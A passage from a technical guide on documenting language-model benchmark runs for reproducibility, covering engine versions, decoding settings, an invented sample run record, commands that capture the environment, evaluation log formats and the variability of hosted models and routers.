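Since the Olmo 3 change, vLLM has taken its code for that model from the installed version of transformers, so a record of an Olmo 3 run needs both version numbers. Comparing the two engines is also a weaker check for this model than it used to be, because a bug in the shared code would affect both.

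The last change in the table affects models whose configuration files specify one set of weights for both embedding tokens and producing logits, but whose weight files contain a separate output layer. vLLM now loads that layer, which can change every logit.

The notes don't include measurements of how these changes affect benchmark scores, and the effect may be small for most models. Setting `VLLM_ALLREDUCE_USE_FLASHINFER=0` turns off the new all-reduce, but an evaluator who wants the old Olmo 3 code has to install an older version of vLLM. The evaluator should repeat the agreement test after an upgrade.

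The vLLM project also publishes several builds of version 0.29.0, with separate container images for CUDA 13.0 and 12.9 (two versions of NVIDIA's GPU software), AMD GPUs, Intel GPUs, and CPUs. The record should therefore identify the build as well as the version.

### What to record

A complete record covers everything that can change the tokens or the way the harness scores them.

| Field | What to write down | Reason |
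|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repository and commit hash | A branch such as `main` can move to new files |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Commit hash of each, or the hash of a local file | Makers can change them without changing the weights |
| Engine | Name, version, build and source of the model code | Defaults, kernels and bugs differ between versions |
| Libraries | PyTorch, transformers and kernel libraries such as FlashInfer | They do much of the arithmetic |
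| CUDA and driver | Both version numbers | A container includes CUDA but uses the host's driver |
| GPU | Exact model, number and how they share the work | These affect the choice of kernel and the order of sums |
| Precision | Format of weights, arithmetic and KV cache; quantization method | Each affects rounding, and quantization changes the weights |
| Prompt | One rendered prompt in full, and token IDs for all | They reveal extra tokens, dates and system messages |
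| Decoding | Every value the engine used, including defaults, limits and stops | An omitted value can differ between engines |
| Serving | Offline or server, maximum batch, caching, CUDA graphs, speculative decoding | These change the order of calculations |
| Determinism | Batch-invariant mode and multiprocessing setting | They determine whether the same text should come back |
| Seeds | For the engine, each request and any shuffling | The samples and the order of options depend on them |
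| Harness | Commit hash, task version, options and dataset commit | They determine the questions and their wording |
| Scoring | Extraction code; for a model grader, its version and prompt | The same output can get different marks |
| Outputs | Tokens, text, extracted answer, score and finish reason for every item | Others can rescore them and run paired tests |

The harness belongs in the record even though it isn't part of the inference stack. Published MMLU scores for the LLaMA 65B model include 63.7 and 48.8, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses.

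The scoring code matters even when the model's calculations are identical. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If ℓ is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, then

perplexity = exp(ℓ / N).

Some programs calculate perplexity with N as the number of tokens, others with N as the number of words. For Llama 2 7B on the WikiText dataset, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same ℓ. If a report doesn't say which was used, a reader might attribute the difference to the engine.

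Saved outputs can show faults that aren't visible in a summary score. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, on three models and compared the results with HELM's published records. On one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common. Both runs selected questions in the same way, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows they were drawn from. On another, the published answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. The researchers could find the empty answers but couldn't always trace such differences to a cause, because the old records lacked details of the serving software.

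Saving outputs also takes little disk space. If a model gives five answers to each of 198 questions, and the answers average 10,000 tokens, the total is about ten million token IDs, or roughly 70 MB of text before compression. Regenerating results can cost much more than storing them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, assuming answers of only 20 tokens.

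Questions that appear online may end up in a later model's training data, so publishing everything isn't always wise. For a private benchmark, the evaluator can publish the item numbers, scores and hashes, and share the text on request.

### A filled-in record

This record describes one run on a vLLM server. The model and all the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```yaml
run: reasoner-8b-gpqa-01
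purpose: final run
started: 2026-11-16 09:12 UTC

model:
  repository: example-lab/Reasoner-8B
  weights_commit: 4e1b7d
  tokenizer_commit: 4e1b7d
  chat_template_sha256: 91d05a

software:
  engine: vLLM 0.29.0, CUDA 13.0 build
  image_digest: sha256:7ac2f8
  model_code: vLLM's own
  libraries: packages.txt
  driver: 580.95.05

hardware: one NVIDIA H100, 80 GB

precision:
  weights_and_arithmetic: bfloat16
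  kv_cache: bfloat16
  quantization: none

prompt:
  template_arguments: enable_thinking=true
  system_message: none
  worked_examples: 0
  rendered_example: prompt_000.txt
  token_ids: items.jsonl

decoding:
  temperature: 0.6
  top_p: 0.95
  top_k: 20
  min_p: 0
  repetition_penalty: 1.0
  presence_penalty: 0
  frequency_penalty: 0
  max_tokens: 32768
  stop_tokens: 2 and 7
  stop_strings: none

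serving:
  mode: server, no other users
  max_model_len: 40960
  max_num_seqs: 64
  prefix_caching: on
  cuda_graphs: on
  speculative_decoding: off
  batch_invariant: off
  multiprocessing: on

seeds:
  engine: 0
  requests: 100000 * repeat + question number
  option_order: 7

evaluation:
  benchmark: GPQA Diamond, 198 questions, commit d20c3e
  harness: lm-evaluation-harness, commit b83d46
  task_file_sha256: 0f6e92
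  answers_per_question: 5

results:
  accuracy: 58.4%
  standard_error: 3.0 points
  reached_length_limit: 7 of 990
  no_answer_found: 9 of 990
  failed_requests: 0
  outputs: items.jsonl, 990 rows, sha256 c5a871
```

Batch-invariant mode was off, so anyone who repeats this run should expect a similar score but not identical text. The two scores should usually differ by less than the standard error of 3.0 points suggests, because much of that error comes from the choice of questions, which is the same in both runs.

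A paper can include the most important fields in two sentences and link to the rest:

> We ran Reasoner-8B (commit 4e1b7d) in BF16 with vLLM 0.29.0 on one H100, using the model's own chat template with thinking on, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, no repetition penalty and at most 32,768 new tokens. It scored 58.4% (standard error 3.0 points) on GPQA Diamond, with five answers per question graded by lm-evaluation-harness (commit b83d46). Our repository contains the full record and all outputs.

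If space is very short, the model's exact name, the engine's version and the decoding method fit in one sentence. Pape and colleagues do this for the classifier in their survey, a quantized Qwen3 model that they ran with greedy decoding in vLLM 0.13.0.

### Capturing the details automatically

Copying settings by hand invites mistakes, and most of the record can come from commands. The first step is to replace the branch name with a commit hash before the run:

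```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

commit = HfApi().model_info(
    "example-lab/Reasoner-8B", revision="main").sha
```

The evaluator then passes this hash to the engine as the revision of both the weights and the tokenizer. If vLLM runs in a Docker container, four more commands capture most of the software and hardware:

```bash
IMAGE=vllm/vllm-openai:v0.29.0
mkdir -p run

# vllm-eval is the name of the running container
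docker inspect --format '{{index .RepoDigests 0}}' $IMAGE > run/image.txt
docker exec vllm-eval vllm collect-env > run/environment.txt
docker exec vllm-eval python3 -m pip freeze > run/packages.txt
docker logs vllm-eval > run/server.log 2>&1
```

- **Container digest.** A tag such as `v0.29.0` is a label that the publisher can move to another image. The digest is a fingerprint of the image itself, so it always refers to the same files.
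- **`vllm collect-env`.** This prints the versions of vLLM, PyTorch, CUDA and the driver, along with the GPU models. It has to run inside the container, because the host may have different libraries.
- **Package list.** `pip freeze` gives the exact version of every installed Python package. For a run in transformers, the same list and the output of `transformers env` cover most of the software.
- **Server log.** The start-up messages include the number format, context length and other settings that the engine chose. The evaluator should save the log after the run, so that it also contains any errors.

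Logs can contain credentials such as API keys and Hugging Face tokens. vLLM 0.29.0 removes these from its start-up log, according to the release notes, so anyone publishing a log from an older version should search it for them first.

In EleutherAI's harness, `--log_samples` and `--output_path` write each item's prompt, output and score to a file. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *evaluation config*, values in `gen_kwargs` override the task's defaults, so the task's own file isn't a reliable record of the decoding settings. Turning on `show_config` prints the full configuration at the end of the run.

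Harness logs contain only the settings that the harness sent, not those that the server filled in, so the evaluator should also copy one entry from vLLM's request log into the record.

### Shared formats and official guidance

A shared format makes records from different harnesses comparable. Every Eval Ever is a public database and a JSON format for its entries. It includes converters for logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. Each entry describes one run, and an optional second file holds the individual answers.

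Inspect writes its own detailed log, which according to Batzner and colleagues contains the task and its arguments, the dataset, the model's path, package versions, generation settings, scores and a full trace of every sample. If vLLM runs as a separate server, the package versions Inspect records don't identify the server's software, so the evaluator has to add that information to the record.

Official guidance is more general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't list the fields that evaluators should record.

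The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and is more specific about records. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, commit hash of the code, inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that trial runs don't end up in the results.

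The table compares the two formats and the Network's guidance with the fields above. "Extra details" means that Every Eval Ever has no dedicated field for the information but accepts it in a general one.

| Field | Every Eval Ever | Inspect log | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name; commit in extra details | Model path | Version |
| Engine and libraries | Engine; the rest in extra details | Package versions, perhaps not the server's | "Known serving details" |
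| GPU and driver | Extra details | No standard field | Not mentioned |
| Precision | Extra details | Only if the evaluator sets it | Quantization by providers |
| Prompt | Text of each input | Messages for each sample | Inputs and templates |
| Token IDs | Counts only | Counts only | Not mentioned |
| Decoding | Main settings | Settings sent | Yes, with reasons |
| Batching, caching, determinism | Extra details | Only if the evaluator sets them | Mentions batching as a source of variation |
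| Seeds | Extra details | Only if the evaluator sets them | Not mentioned |
| Harness and scoring | Harness version, metric and grader | Task, arguments and scorers | Code commit and scoring configuration |
| Individual outputs | Optional second file | Yes | Yes, including a grader's logs |

Inspect and Every Eval Ever cover the questions, answers and scores well, but the GPU, the driver and the engine's flags are the details most likely to be missing. An evaluator who uses either format should therefore attach the environment report and server log.

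A valid Every Eval Ever entry can be very incomplete, because the format requires only a few fields. Batzner and colleagues chose this so that the database could accept older results with missing information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, sets out principles for reporting all kinds of evaluations, including those that aren't automated.

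Conversion can also lose information. If the converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numeric score for an item, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer incorrect. A paired test on the converted file would then count a missing result as a wrong answer. It's safer to run paired tests on the original log and keep that log alongside the converted file.

### Hosted models and routers

When another company runs the model, the evaluator can't see most of the inference stack. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend keeping different records for each of three kinds of service.

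| Who runs the model | What to report |
|---|---|
| The evaluator | Engine and version, exact model files and precision, hardware, decoding settings, template handling and optimizations; if possible, a container or pinned dependency file |
| A hosting company | Provider, exact model name, date, all request settings, and any revision number or system fingerprint in the response |
| A router, which passes requests to other hosts | Router and API version, routing policy, the host and model that answered each request, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

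A system fingerprint is a code that identifies the provider's current set-up, so a new fingerprint shows that the set-up has changed. A fallback sends a request to another host when the first one fails. The survey of 200 engines included 51 hosting platforms and 28 routers. All 51 platforms were proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their code.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) measured how much models' answers vary when requests go through OpenRouter, a popular router, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*. They asked eight open-weight models to classify sentences from British political manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, at temperature 0. The requests went to 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time.

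This is a strict measure. If each request had a 1.3% chance of returning an unusual label, only about 27% of sentences would get 100 identical labels. The figures show that the labels did not repeat exactly, but most individual labels could still have been reliable.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts rather than between them, so choosing one host wouldn't have solved the problem. The same task was perfectly repeatable on the researchers' own hardware, but the outputs were short labels, so this doesn't show that long answers from a busy private server would repeat too.

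Switching hosts can also shift results in one direction. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, ran gpt-oss-120b through two services because the first didn't return log-probabilities. The model name, prompts and greedy decoding were the same, but the verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases (78%). In 28 cases, the first service's verdict took a side and the second's was "Conflicting", while the reverse happened in five.

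The error rates on the two services were 48.3% and 38.8%. The paper doesn't claim that they differ, because their confidence intervals overlap. But both services judged the same cases, and a paired test on the split of 28 to 5 gives a p-value below 0.0001. This is strong evidence that the services differ, though it covers only one model and one task.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to use a router. The researchers tested two open-weight models through OpenRouter, with two hosts for each. They kept the same host throughout each run, turned fallbacks off in every request and saved the host's name from the responses. In all 200 runs, the recorded host matched the chosen one. They reported results for each host separately and described the combined result as coming from a fixed mixture of hosts.

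Evaluators who use a hosted model should save each complete request and response, including the metadata, because they can't recover these later. Repeating a small fixed set of questions at the start and end of the evaluation can reveal a change in the service that the metadata doesn't show. The Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a host may use quantized weights, a faulty template or a shorter context length. If the developer publishes a test for hosts, evaluators can use it as another check.

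If the evaluator can't fix the route or the model revision, Pape and colleagues advise describing the result as time-dependent. The date should then appear next to the score. When exact repetition matters, it is better to download the weights and run them on hardware the evaluator controls.
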